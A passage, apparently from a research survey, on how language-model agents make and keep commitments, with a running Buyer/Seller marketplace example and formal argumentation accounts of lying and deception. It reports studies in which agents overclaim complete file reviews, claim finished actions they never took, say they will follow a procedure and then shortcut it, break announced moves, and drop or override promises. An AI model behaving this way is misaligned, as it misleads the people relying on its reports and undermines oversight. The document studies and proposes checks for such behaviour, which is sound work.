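If the Buyer never asks and the report never comes up, the Seller's lie leaves an active truth entry and a conditional grounds entry, just as an honest statement would. Singh suggests treating unchallenged claims as consensus that commits the whole group. This would be a bad rule for a marketplace, because it would make a Buyer answerable for the Seller's falsehood just for not objecting.

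Some evidence also suggests that language models accept claims they can't check. In *The Civilization Framework*, Liu (2026) gave a model questions along with an incorrect claim from another source. The model adopted the claim in 4.2% of cases when it had full means of checking. Without them, it did so in 54.2% of cases if the claim came first, and in 31.6% if it had already fixed its own answer. Liu treats these results as exploratory because the experiment failed a planned check on the model's tool use, but being able to check had a very large effect.

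The best reply is that an active entry doesn't certify anything. If a claim is found to be false two years later, its entry still becomes a violation with the original date. The Buyer can also challenge claims at random, or challenge every claim on which a payment depends. These challenges take the hearer time and messages, so a marketplace may prefer to require grounds for certain claims from the start.

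An honest mistake creates the opposite problem, because a Seller that sincerely misread the contract is still recorded as violating its commitment. Peirce's description of assertion, which Marsili quotes, exempts a speaker who has "a definite and sufficient excuse". On Marsili's account, a false assertion makes criticism permissible but not compulsory. A violation can therefore start an inquiry in which the Seller offers its excuse, supported by evidence about what it believed. The Buyer will often care more about getting its money back. *Monitoring Time-Aware Commitments Within Agent-Based Simulation Environments* (Chesani, Mello and colleagues, 2011) adds compensation to the commitment life cycle, which would let a Seller make up for a violation, for instance by replacing the faulty units.

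Holding agents accountable for every false statement will also encourage them to hedge. A Seller that writes "the batch probably meets the limit" gives the Buyer less to rely on, but the Buyer can see the hedge before paying.

A dishonest agent can fulfill its commitments by luck. A lie may happen to be true, or the Seller may promise a report it never meant to send and another part of its system may send it anyway. Marsili (2016), in *Lying by promising*, concludes that a promise is insincere, and therefore a lie, only if the speaker intends not to keep it or believes that they won't. The ledger doesn't record intentions or beliefs, so a fulfilled entry shows that the Buyer got what it was owed but is at best weak evidence that the Seller was sincere.

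### Who owes the report on Friday

The model instance that wrote Monday's promise may end the same day, and then no one can hold it to the promise on Friday. A new instance with the same weights will have no record of the promise unless it appears in the new context. By Singh's standard, the promise was unjustified from the start if nothing in the Seller's system was able to carry it out.

Engineers can deal with most of this by storing commitments outside the model. In Liu's design, agents are interchangeable and hold no authoritative records. Open commitments are kept in a person's persistent ledger, and any of that person's agents can take them over. The Seller's debtor field should therefore name something that will still exist on Friday. The instance and model version can go in separate fields to help explain failures.

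Whether the model itself can be the lasting debtor is disputed. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an entity can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it deals with can sanction it. Models fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first condition, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that nobody can sanction these models. A marketplace could suspend the Seller's account, but the operator would lose the business, not the model. Butlin and Viebahn also consider proxy assertions, which an AI system generates on behalf of a human. If the Seller's sentences are proxy assertions, its operator is the natural debtor.

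Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, objects that commitments in speech are always directed at the speaker, so passing them to an owner leaves part of the responsibility unassigned. Löhr thinks this part is best attributed to the chatbot, so either chatbots don't really speak or we have to broaden our notion of responsibility. Others look for a middle position. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, call chatbots "proto-assertors", and Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, argues that machines' utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees.

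The law has mostly held the operator responsible for what an agent says. In the Air Canada case, a judge held the airline responsible for its chatbot's bad advice about refunds (MacCarthy, *AI companies should be liable for the illegal conduct of AI chatbots*). Liu traces the principle to American statutes on electronic transactions, one of which treats an electronic agent as a tool of the person using it. A 2024 United Nations model law on automated contracting takes the same approach.

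Marsili's two components of commitment suggest a workable division between the model and its operator. The model can handle the discursive responsibility, since it can answer "How do you know?" and retract claims. The operator takes on the accountability, since it can pay compensation and has a reputation to lose. The Buyer still challenges the speaker, which answers part of Löhr's objection, and nobody has to decide whether the model is responsible for anything in its own right.

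The creditor needs the same treatment. If the Buyer is also a language model, the Seller might persuade it to release the promise, and the Buyer's operator would lose a claim without knowing it. Liu's protocol requires both sides to countersign decisions that change the state of a commitment, but not routine updates. A marketplace could similarly require the Buyer's operator to approve releases above a certain value.

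### Commitments in messages between language models

Ben Khaled and Monticolo attach a commitment to every type of message in their graph-based protocol, not only to INFORM. The receiver of a REQUEST must return the result or an error message, and the receiver of a QUERY must answer truthfully. An audit log makes the commitments visible. These rules suit agents within one company better than a Buyer and a Seller, since a REQUEST binds its receiver before the receiver has accepted anything. INFORM is also a weak guarantee, since a sender keeps its commitment even if it passes on a wrong figure from the graph.

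*GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses conditional commitments between two agents in Minecraft. One agent might owe the other some planks, and the other owes a crafting table once the software has verified that the planks arrived. The software records the delivery as an event, so the first agent's commitment stays fulfilled after the planks are gone. It checks separately whether the agents kept their commitments and whether they completed the original task, because agents can keep an agreement that doesn't accomplish the task. Small models using the protocol's compact notation succeeded as often as models using free-form messages, and their median time to form a commitment was 68.2% shorter. The agents had no reason to deceive each other, though, so the experiment doesn't show how the protocol would cope with a dishonest agent.

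In some recent systems, a "commit" is instead a signed record that enough agents endorsed an answer. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own protocol could certify the wrong answer. Five honest agents voted that the evidence for a claim was insufficient, and three voted that it supported the claim. Two faulty agents joined the three, creating a tie, and the tie-breaking rule certified the verdict of the honest minority. The signatures were all valid, so a signed ledger is good evidence of who said what but not of whether it is true.

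Xu and colleagues also tried to filter out faulty agents by comparing the reasons that agents gave in free text. Honest agents' reasons differed from one another too much for this to work, but a stricter output format reduced the differences twenty-fold. Software that extracts commitments from ordinary English may well face similar variation. The Seller could avoid some of this variation by attaching its ledger entries to the message in a fixed format, so that the Buyer can correct the entries before relying on them.

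## Checking whether agents keep their commitments

On Monday the Seller promised to send the full report by Friday 17:00, and the ledger lists the promise as active. But the Seller may have no way to send anything on Friday, or it may drop the promise because someone with no right to cancel it wrote "don't bother". It may also simply not send the report, or send half of it and call it complete. In 2026 researchers tested language-model agents for each kind of failure, mostly without having to estimate what the agents believed.

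### Promises the agent cannot keep

A chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" usually won't run again until the user writes to it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) define an empty commitment as a promise to act after the current turn that nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry out. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and handing back control. Whether a promise is empty depends only on how the operator has set up the agent, so a tester can check this without waiting until the promised action is due.

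The Seller's promise could be empty in three ways:

- Capability failure: the Seller has no tool for sending files.
- Temporal failure: it can send files, but it runs only when the Buyer writes, and it has no scheduler to start it on Friday.
- Agentive failure: it says "Our quality team will send you the report" but has no way to give that team a task.

By Singh's standard, an empty commitment is unjustified from the start, but it isn't necessarily a lie. Operators normally give a model descriptions of its tools but don't tell it whether it will run again, so it may commit to doing something on Friday without having been told that it won't be running then.

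Even if the Seller has the right tool, such as a scheduler, it still has to call that tool. Tang and colleagues call a promise anchored when the agent makes the enabling call in the same turn, and unanchored when it says "I'll remind you at 9" and calls nothing. An agent that says "Done, reminder set" without making any call has made a false action claim, which is a statement about the past rather than a promise.

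They collected 293 requests that invite a promise, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", and put them to models in five set-ups. One had no tools, and one had basic tools such as a clock and a calculator. The other three added to the basic tools a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass tickets to human staff. A checker then labelled each reply:

1. A language model, the detector, reads the reply and extracts every promise of later action, noting who is to act, when, and what abilities that would take. It does not see which set-up the agent was in.
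2. Fixed rules compare each promise with the set-up and the tool calls. "Tomorrow" needs a scheduler and "next time we talk" needs a memory.
3. The same language model, with a different prompt, judges whether the reply claims a finished action, declines the request or asks a question.

With no tools and no information about their runtime, four small open-weight models (8 to 14 billion parameters) failed in 45.9% of replies, with empty commitments in 37.2% and false action claims in 8.7%. A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in 4.4% and made no false action claims in 5,860 replies. It mostly said that it couldn't do what the user wanted. GPT-6.1 Sol was also the checker, so it graded its own replies, and it ran at a different sampling temperature. These flaws in the comparison seem unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

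The 45.9% depends heavily on the mix of requests. About half came from templates that Tang and colleagues wrote, and these failed more often (51.7%) than requests taken from voice-assistant commands (26.2%) or customer-support data (12.0%). Requests to remember something for next time failed most often, at 82.0%. No request from public chatbot logs passed their review, because users of those chatbots rarely asked for something to happen later.

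Speaking for a company changes the kind of promise a Seller is likely to make. When the prompt cast the small models as support agents for a utility company, they failed less often, in 30.6% of replies. But the share of their commitments that promised action by a colleague or team rose from 1.3% to 27.3%.

### Three fixes and what they cost

The simplest fix adds a few facts to the prompt, such as "You cannot act between messages". A stronger fix, the capability card, adds instructions to call the scheduler now or say plainly that the model can't do the task. The third runs the checker on each finished reply and has the model rewrite any that fail. Any of the three may lead a model to refuse requests it could have served, which Tang and colleagues call over-refusal. The table gives the change for the small models in percentage points.

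| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Over-refusal with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the runtime | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting the reply looks like the best fix, although with a memory tool it raised over-refusal by 5.0 points. It also changes only the wording, so a reply that promised a reminder now admits there won't be one, and the user still gets no reminder. None of the fixes reliably made the models call the scheduler they had.

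In the row for plain facts, failures without tools fell from 45.9% to 25.0%, so ignorance of the runtime probably explains a good part of them. The remaining promises came from models that had just read that they couldn't act later. Hollinsworth and colleagues treat clear evidence in the context as grounds for attributing a belief, and by that standard these promises look like knowing falsehoods. But models this small may well never have connected what they read with what they promised. A tester should first ask such a model, neutrally, whether it will be running on Friday.

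Two people labelled 300 replies from the small models to test the checker. They agreed almost perfectly about the outcome on the 100 replies that both labelled, with a kappa of 0.94 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The checker's kappa against their labels was 0.70. It caught 92% of the failures they found, but 31% of its alarms were false, typically because it mistook a refusal or a clarifying question for a promise. If we remove the false alarms and add nothing back for missed failures, the failure rate is still 31.5% of replies, down from 45.9%. There were no human labels for GPT-6.1 Sol, so its 4.4% could contain a larger share of false alarms.

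### Who may cancel a promise

Suppose the Seller can send the report, and on Wednesday somebody writes in a shared channel, "We don't need that report any more." Under Fornara and Colombetti's rules, only the creditor, here the Buyer, can release a commitment, so the Seller has to know whether the writer speaks for the Buyer. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, call the right to release a promise "standing". The creditor has standing, and so does anyone the creditor has named to decide or the operator's policy authorises. Rank doesn't give anyone standing, so by default the creditor's manager doesn't have it, but a junior colleague the creditor left in charge does.

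The experimenters tested this in scripted office chats. In a typical one, Alice asks the assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do so in words the experimenters wrote. Later, Alice, her named delegate, another colleague, her manager or a bot cancels the request outright, hints at cancelling it, or passes on what Alice supposedly said. In some chats, Alice cancels and a colleague then writes "go ahead with it after all". Software later announces that the agenda is final, and the experimenters check whether the assistant books the room. Combining these variations with eight kinds of task gave 1,440 episodes. The experimenters used 1,080 for the results and the other 360 for tuning.

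An assistant can drop its promise to book the room at the request of someone who has no authority to cancel it, which is unauthorized release, or it can book the room after Alice or her delegate has cancelled, which is creditor override. A test needs to measure both errors, because an assistant that never dropped a promise would score perfectly on unauthorized release and as badly as possible on creditor override.

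Smaller models tended to book the room despite a cancellation. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 69% of runs after Alice herself had cancelled. It typically replied that it understood and wouldn't book the room, then booked it a few messages later when the agenda was final. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this when Alice cancelled directly, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when an ordinary colleague told it to. GPT-6.1 Sol also dropped the promise on a colleague's word, in 83% of runs.

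Some of those drops were unrelated to the colleague. Qwen3.8-27B also failed to act in 31% of runs where nobody had cancelled, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 17%, largely because one kind of task required an announcement but didn't supply its text. Wei and colleagues therefore also calculate a rate of unauthorized release that excludes that task, includes hints and bot notices as well as outright cancellations, and subtracts the drops that happen anyway. This adjusted rate is 42% for Qwen3.8-27B and 27% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

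A one-paragraph policy saying who may cancel brought both models' net rate to about zero. It did little to reduce the smaller models' override, which suggests that they lose track of the cancellation rather than misapply the rule. When a colleague revived a cancelled request and there was no policy, five of the six models wrongly acted on the message in 67% to 100% of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%.

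### A ledger that the agent keeps for itself

If the smaller models lose track of cancellations, a written record should help. Wei and colleagues gave five of the models tools to keep their own commitment ledgers and showed each model its ledger after every message. They left out GPT-6.1 Sol because it did not override. In the table, override and wrong releases are shares of the relevant runs, and accuracy is the share of runs in which the model did everything right, including telling the creditor when a delegate had cancelled.

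| Model | Override without / with ledger (no policy) | Wrong releases entered: ledger only | Wrong releases entered: ledger and policy | Accuracy: policy only | Accuracy: ledger and policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% / 6% | 67% | 46% | 44% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% / 0% | 77% | 1% | 63% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% / 4% | 84% | 14% | 59% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% / 24% | 85% | 68% | 35% | 40% |
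| gpt-6-luna | 21% / 0% | 42% | 0% | 49% | 83% |

The ledger nearly eliminated override in every model except Llama, which recorded releases but largely ignored them. Without a policy, the models also recorded cancellations from people who had no authority to make them, then acted on those entries. Gemma's net unauthorized release rose from 11% to 55%. A ledger makes an agent's actions consistent with its entries, but this doesn't help if the agent records whatever the last speaker wanted.

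In all five models, accuracy was higher with both the ledger and the policy than with the policy alone, but only gpt-6-luna's improvement was clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty.

The contents of the entry also matter. In another experiment, the software kept the record instead of the model, and at first it listed only the open promise and the person the assistant owed it to. Gemma's override rate rose from 53% to 74%, presumably because the record still listed the promise to Alice as open after she had cancelled it. Adding a line for releases by people with standing lowered the rate to 32%. The Seller's ledger should therefore store the creditor's name, the current state of each promise, and who last changed it.

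In these artificial chats, Alice always answers truthfully and nobody else answers. Dropping or overriding a promise isn't a lie, though it can leave the creditor with a false belief. When a delegate cancelled and there was no policy, each model told the creditor in at most 19% of runs.

### Whether agents do what they announced

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* found that nine models departed from the actions they had announced to other models in 56.6% of scenarios on average. The rates ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

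The scenarios come from six standard games. In the public goods game, for instance, each player has five tokens and can put any number of them into a pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally. Suppose three players each announce that they will contribute all five. If they all do, each receives 7.5. If one contributes nothing while the other two contribute all five, that player keeps 5 tokens and gets 5 from the pool, for a total of 10. The others get 5 each, and the group's total falls from 22.5 to 20.

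The experimenters sorted departures from the announcement by who would gain if all the other players did what they announced. The last column shows how often the models made each type of departure when it was possible in the game.

| Type | Effect on the agent | Effect on the group | Taken when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | gains | no loss | 72.9% |
| Selfish | gains | loses | 38.4% |
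| Altruistic | no gain | gains | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | no gain | no gain | 19.3% |

So the models were about twice as likely to take a profitable departure that hurt nobody as one that hurt the group. Some of the win-win departures are hard to fault. In the weakest-link game, a player's payoff is three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own effort. If a player announces an effort of 5 and everyone else announces 0, it loses 10 points by keeping its word. Switching to 0 avoids that loss and leaves no other player worse off.

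A more basic problem is that the models did not make the announcements. The experimenters went through every possible combination and told the model "You publicly announced" followed by an action. The prompt also gave the model the goal of maximizing its final payout. The promises may not have been the models' own. Under Fornara and Colombetti's rules, an agent can't create a commitment for another without the other's acceptance, and a model free to choose might never have announced an effort of 5.

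*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* defends the design by pointing out that it gives every model the same opportunities and separates the decision to deviate from the decision about what to announce. This is a good argument. The paper adds that models that break assigned commitments would probably break their own too, but this is a guess and could easily be wrong, since an agent that chooses its own announcement can choose one it is willing to keep.

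The experiment has a better defence that the paper doesn't use. An instance that has to keep on Friday a promise made on Monday often knows about it only from a line in its context, and the models in these games are in nearly the same position. Read this way, the experiment shows how instances treat commitments they inherit, at least when the prompt gives them a payoff to maximize and no reason to care about their word. It doesn't show how often models make promises they intend to break, and on Marsili's account that intention is what would make a promise a lie.

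Similar caution applies to the finding that most models broke their word without showing that they knew it. GPT-5.1 rated 20,428 explanations on a five-point scale, from not mentioning the announcement to reasoning strategically about it, and most received low scores. But the prompt asked for only "brief reasoning". A model could write one line about its payoff whether or not it had registered the conflict with its announcement, so these scores are weak evidence against the theorem that liars believe they are lying.

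### Promises in the models' own words

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) examines agreements that the models made themselves. A user tells an assistant to open each file individually, and the assistant says it will, but its tool-call log then shows a single batch call for all fifty files. Shin defines the compliance gap as the share of sessions in which the model said it would comply minus the share in which it complied.

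Six models never complied in 60 sessions with the default wording. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten of its sessions and used the shortcut in all ten. However, Shin gives the default wording only as "check these files", which hardly rules out a batch call. When the prompt said "do NOT batch read", compliance rose to between 90% and 100% in four of the models, but stayed at 0% for GPT-4o and reached only 10% for Llama 3.3 70B. Vague instructions therefore seem to partly explain the lack of compliance under the default wording. All six models are also well behind the current ones.

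The differences between tasks are more convincing. Models recorded a reason for each decision, as instructed, in 97% of sessions. They masked personal data before analysing it in only 4%, although that task offered no batch tool as a shortcut. Shin's explanation is that training rewards visible, helpful text, and the answer shows a written reason but not the order of the steps. The experiments fit this explanation but don't test it directly. A single correcting message restored compliance in all 30 sessions that used the default wording.

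The most useful result for the Buyer is that readers who see only the text often can't tell whether the model followed the procedure. Nine people read the output of 29 sessions without the logs, and the majority recognised none of the 15 in which the model had followed it. Language models given the same text chose the right one of three labels in 40% to 53% of cases on average, compared with 33% for guessing, whereas automatic scoring of the logs was at least 95% accurate. Shin also offers a proof that nobody could recover the gap from text. The proof assumes that whatever the text fails to predict about the behaviour is statistically independent of the text, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Even without the proof, these results give the Buyer reason to ask for the log.

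### Whether the report of the work is true

On Friday the Seller might write "I checked all the test files, and the full report is attached." Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested such statements in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents built on twelve models to review a set of files, for example to audit a billing service's security or vet a collection of proofs, and to describe how they had scoped the review. All the files fit into each model's context window, and nothing in the prompt encouraged cheating.

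A program used the log to determine which files each agent had read. It counted a whole file as read if even one line found in no other file entered the agent's context, and it included files read by a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts). Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

Skipping files isn't dishonest if the agent says so, but agents did this in only 19.6% of the incomplete reviews. In 52.8% the agent claimed to have read everything, and in 27.5% it didn't mention that it had skipped files. Smyth and colleagues call both misleading. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

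The two forms of misleading correspond roughly to making a false statement and withholding information, and a checker that looks only for false statements would rank the models inaccurately. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in 9.8% of its incomplete reviews, the lowest rate of any model. But it didn't mention the gap in another 65.9%, so about three quarters of its incomplete reviews were misleading. Claude Opus 5 made explicit false claims in 59.0% of its incomplete reviews but never misled by omission alone.

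The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed the most, 76.8%, but their users knew the files needed another check.

Using more agents did not solve the problem. In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or forbade subagents. Requiring subagents made complete reviews more common, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete misled the reader.

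None of this requires a view about intent, as Smyth and colleagues stress, and it doesn't quite show that the agent knew its claim was false. The evidence against the claim is usually in the agent's own context, in its tool calls. But a main agent that relied on its helpers may not know that they skipped a file. To find out, a tester could copy the agent at the end of its work and ask the copy, with nothing at stake, which files nobody opened.

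The rates come from five scenarios that the researchers deliberately made demanding, because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. An agent summarising three short documents will probably do much better. The researchers developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between companies.

### Turning free text into commitments

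In these studies, logs show whether the agent called the scheduler, whether it booked the room after Alice cancelled, and whether it received any line of a file. A program can check each of these facts against a rule and get the same answer every time. But the log can't establish what the agent committed to do or claimed to have done, which is the other half of the comparison. Those commitments and claims are in ordinary English, so someone has to read them.

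Two of the studies avoided the difficulty by fixing the promise in advance. Wei and colleagues wrote the assistant's promise, and *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* assigned the announcement. This is sensible in an experiment, but a Buyer can't do it when the Seller writes its own messages. Smyth and colleagues instead had a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, decide whether each final report claimed a complete review. Even the office chats needed a judge, because dropping a promise counted as unauthorized release only if the assistant hadn't first asked Alice. The judge agreed well with a human annotator on whether the assistant had asked (kappa 0.94), but less well on whether it had told Alice that it was dropping the promise (kappa 0.64).

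Finding promises in unrestricted conversation is harder still. Tang and colleagues also drew nearly 50,000 replies from 2023–24 chatbot logs. They ran the detector on the replies with promise-like wording and on a random sample of the rest, and estimated that it would flag about 2.7 empty commitments per thousand replies. People then checked 49 of the flagged promises and confirmed 7. Most of the rest were either promises within text the user had asked the chatbot to write, such as a character's line in a story or a sentence in a draft email, or remarks about what the same reply was going to do. The detector was much more reliable on the benchmark, where nearly every request invites a promise. When it found a promise in a reply there, the annotators agreed 94% of the time, but it missed about 31% of the replies in which they found one.

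A checker for the Seller's messages would face both clear and ambiguous commitments. "I will send the full report by Friday 17:00" is easy to interpret. "You'll have everything you need by the weekend" might be a promise of the report, a looser promise or just reassurance, and "let me look into those failures" might refer to the next ten seconds or the next ten days. If the Seller drafts a letter for the Buyer to send to a customer, the promises in the letter are the Buyer's. Even exact rules for deciding whether a promise is feasible, anchored or overdue can give wrong results if the detector misinterprets the sentence.

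Having the Seller write its own ledger entries removes some of this work, but someone still has to notice when a promise in a message is missing from the ledger. The experiment with self-kept ledgers doesn't show how often that would happen, because the experimenters themselves entered the promise they were testing.

Storing the exact sentence next to each extracted entry is probably best, because it lets the creditor spot a misreading. The operator should also have people label a sample of real messages, since a detector's accuracy on a benchmark may be a poor guide to its accuracy in a sales channel. Misreadings are at least easier to find than errors about belief, because the detector identifies what a message means to its reader, and people can check that by reading the same message.

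## Classifying dishonesty by the arguments an agent holds

When a Buyer asks "How do you know?", the commitment ledger records whether the Seller gave grounds in time, but not which reasons the Seller knew and left out. Argumentation frameworks include those reasons, and Caminada uses these frameworks to define dishonesty by comparing what a speaker says with all the arguments the speaker has. This is particularly useful for half-truths such as "388 of 400 units passed", because it can identify the argument whose omission makes a true sentence misleading.

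### Labelling the arguments

Given the record of which arguments attack which, each argument gets one of three labels:

- Accepted: every argument that attacks it is rejected. This includes any argument that nothing attacks.
- Rejected: at least one accepted argument attacks it.
- Abstained: neither of these holds.

A labelling is complete if it follows these rules for every argument, and a framework can have several complete labellings. Suppose the Seller has two conflicting test reports on the same batch, so that "the first report says it passes" and "the second report says it fails" attack each other. The Seller can accept the first and reject the second, do the opposite, or abstain on both. The grounded labelling is the complete labelling with the fewest accepted arguments, which here means abstaining on both. Every framework has exactly one grounded labelling, and its accepted arguments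 form the grounded extension.

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) sets out the standard way to compute the grounded extension. The method starts with the empty set and repeatedly collects every argument that the current set defends, meaning that the set attacks all of the argument's attackers. In Caminada's bank example, argument A is that the bank is near bankruptcy. B, which attacks A, is that the state will save the bank, because the finance minister promised to. C, which attacks B, is that the state can't afford a rescue.

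1. The empty set defends only arguments that have no attackers, so the first result is {C}.
2. {C} defends C, and also A, because C attacks A's only attacker. The result is {A, C}.
3. {A, C} defends nothing new, so the calculation stops.

A and C are therefore accepted and B is rejected.

### Lies, bullshit and deception in a framework

In the example, Bob has all three arguments and Alex has only A, so Bob would be lying if he told Alex to reject A. *Truth, Lies and BS*, Caminada's two-page version of the theory, defines a lie as a statement that is out of line with the speaker's arguments. This includes presenting an argument as justified when it isn't justified in the speaker's framework. Taken literally, the definition means a Seller is lying if it has two conflicting reports and writes "The batch meets the limit", because an abstained argument isn't justified. BIC logic would classify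 the same statement as bullshit, because the Seller believes neither it nor its negation. A checker should probably record such cases separately.

Caminada defines bullshit as a claim based on very few of the relevant arguments the speaker could have had, so bullshit comes in degrees. Alex and Bob both say that the bank is near bankruptcy, but Alex's claim is closer to bullshit because Alex couldn't answer argument B.

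A speaker can believe something firmly and still be bullshitting in this sense, which is impossible in BIC logic. Caminada describes officials who repeated that the world had 40 years of oil left in proven reserves. They were sincere but badly informed. Almost none of them knew the argument against the figure, that oil-producing countries had a motive to exaggerate their reserves because their production quotas depended on them. This definition fits the Seller's sentence "These units will last ten years" better than the BIC definition does, because it applies even if the model picked up some belief about product lifetimes in training. The Seller still has no good reply to the objection that nobody has tested these units for more than a few days.

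Under Caminada's degrees of knowledge, someone who is wrong can rank as more knowledgeable than someone who is right. Suppose Charles has A and B but not C, and wrongly concludes that the bank is safe. Caminada ranks him as more knowledgeable about A than Alex, who is right. In his ranking, two people who disagree pool their arguments, and the one whose position survives counts as better informed. Pooling Alex's A with Charles's A and B leaves A rejected, so Charles ranks higher. Caminada admits that this is controversial and compares Charles to Newton, who knew more than his predecessors even though later theories attacked his. The ranking is defensible, but it means that a well-argued claim can score low for bullshit and still be wrong.

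The third class is deception, in Caminada's narrow sense of misleading someone with correct information. Bob wants Alex to reject A, so he mentions only that the finance minister was on television promising to save the bank. Alex now has A and B and knows nothing that attacks B, so Alex accepts B, rejects A, and concludes that the bank is safe. Bob doesn't believe that conclusion, but the minister did make the promise.

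This kind of deception requires reasoning in which new information can overturn a conclusion. In classical logic, valid reasoning from true premises leads only to true conclusions, so leaving out a premise can only leave the hearer with fewer true conclusions. In a framework, leaving out C lets Alex reach a conclusion that C would have overturned.

Bob can truthfully say "The minister promised to save the bank," but saying "The state will save the bank" would be a lie, because it is the conclusion of argument B, which he rejects. The framework doesn't separate B's premise from its conclusion, so a checker has to record which one the speaker asserted.

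### Dishonest moves in a debate

*Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games* (Sakama, 2012) studies how a player might use false or inaccurate arguments to win a debate. Each player has a private argumentation framework and revises it when the opponent produces new arguments. *Debate Games in Logic Programming* (Sakama, 2013) builds the arguments from rules in each player's knowledge base and gives a courtroom example. The prosecutor claims the suspect is guilty because he had a motive, and the defence replies that there is no evidence. The prosecutor then cites an eyewitness, and the defence objects that it was too dark to see. The prosecutor answers that the light from the victim's apartment was on, though the prosecutor knows it was broken.

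Sakama grades claims by how they relate to the positions that the player could consistently hold:

- Credible: the conclusion holds in all of these positions, for the reason given.
- Misleading: the conclusion holds in all of them, but for a different reason.
- Incredible: the conclusion holds in some positions and not in others.
- Incorrect: the conclusion holds in none, but is compatible with at least one.
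- False: the conclusion contradicts every position.

The prosecutor's last claim is incorrect by these definitions. The broken light removes the reason for thinking that it wasn't dark, but nothing the prosecutor knows implies that it was. Sakama advises a player who wants to win to use a credible claim if there is one, then an incredible one, then an incorrect one, and a false one only as a last resort. A misleading claim never helps, because the player could have defended the same conclusion honestly.

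Sakama also proves that an honest player who knows everything the opponent knows, and more, always wins, and concludes that such a player has no reason to be dishonest. This gives a Buyer little reassurance, even though the Seller knows more about the batch. The theorem applies only to a player who makes credible claims, and the Seller wants to win with "The batch meets the limit", which isn't a credible claim. A language model can also do more than the games allow. Players must build their claims from rules they already have or have just heard, so the prosecutor can ignore the broken light but can't make up a second witness.

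### Catching a selective speaker

A hearer who accuses a speaker of hiding an argument needs some idea of which arguments the speaker has. Takahashi and Yokohama, in *On a Formal Treatment of Deception in Argumentative Dialogues*, therefore give each agent its own framework and a prediction of the other agent's. In their example, Alice wants Bob to apply to Professor Charlie's laboratory and tells him that Charlie is generous. She doesn't mention that Charlie is also strict, which she knows would put Bob off. If Bob knows that Charlie is strict and that Alice knows it too, he can accuse her of hiding it.

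Alice must then offer an excuse at once. If she replies that a strict professor can still help Bob's career, and Bob can't fault this, she has cleared herself. If she has no excuse, she counts as dishonest whether or not she was. An argument is dishonest if it is unacceptable in the speaker's own framework, and suspicious if it is unacceptable in the framework the hearer predicts the speaker has. Neither implies the other, so Alice may be honest and still look suspicious if Bob has misjudged what she knows. This kind of challenge is more precise than the ledger's "How do you know?", but it requires much more knowledge of the speaker.

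Arisaka, Hagiwara and Ito (2019), in *Formulating Manipulable Argumentation with Intra-/Inter-Agent Preferences*, show why it isn't enough to look for contradictions in what a speaker says in public. An earlier method did this by flagging a speaker who had put forward two arguments connected by an odd number of attacks. It wrongly accuses people who honestly change their minds, and it misses a liar who never states the incriminating argument. Arisaka and colleagues propose a different check:

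1. Take the framework of everything said in public, and the hearer's model of the speaker's private framework.
2. Work out which sets of arguments are acceptable in each.
3. Keep only the arguments in the announcement under suspicion.
4. Report deception if no combination that the speaker presents as acceptable is one that the speaker could privately accept.

The party game Mafia provides an example. The killer claims to be the detective and accuses the real detective of being the killer. The two claims are consistent with each other, so the earlier method doesn't detect a lie. The real detective can detect it with the new check, because he knows who the killer is and knows that the killer knows it too. An ordinary civilian lacks this knowledge and can't detect the lie. In the detective's model, known facts also outrank other arguments, because otherwise the killer could announce made-up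 attacks on those facts.

The killer can still escape by being vague. The killer can't know whether the other player is the detective, so suggesting that the other player might be bluffing doesn't contradict anything the killer is known to believe.

### Building the speaker's framework from a language model

A Buyer usually has to guess the Seller's arguments. According to *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (2020), keeping arguments private gives a player a strategic advantage. A tester who can run the model can remove much of that advantage by asking it directly for its arguments.

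It is less clear which arguments a language model "has". Its context contains facts from which it could build arguments, and it can produce some argument for almost any conclusion. A workable substitute is the set of arguments that the model produces for both sides when it has no reason to favour either:

1. In a fresh conversation, give the model the same documents but no sales instruction. Ask for the best arguments for and against the claim, then for the best reply to each argument, and continue until the replies contain nothing new. Repeat this several times and keep the arguments that recur.
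2. Ask, for each pair of arguments, whether one attacks the other.
3. Compute the grounded labelling with ordinary software.
4. Compare the labels with what the model told its audience. Look for conclusions that it asserted but its framework rejects, and for accepted arguments that it left out.
5. To check for deception, add what the model said to a list of the hearer's arguments and compute the hearer's labels as well.

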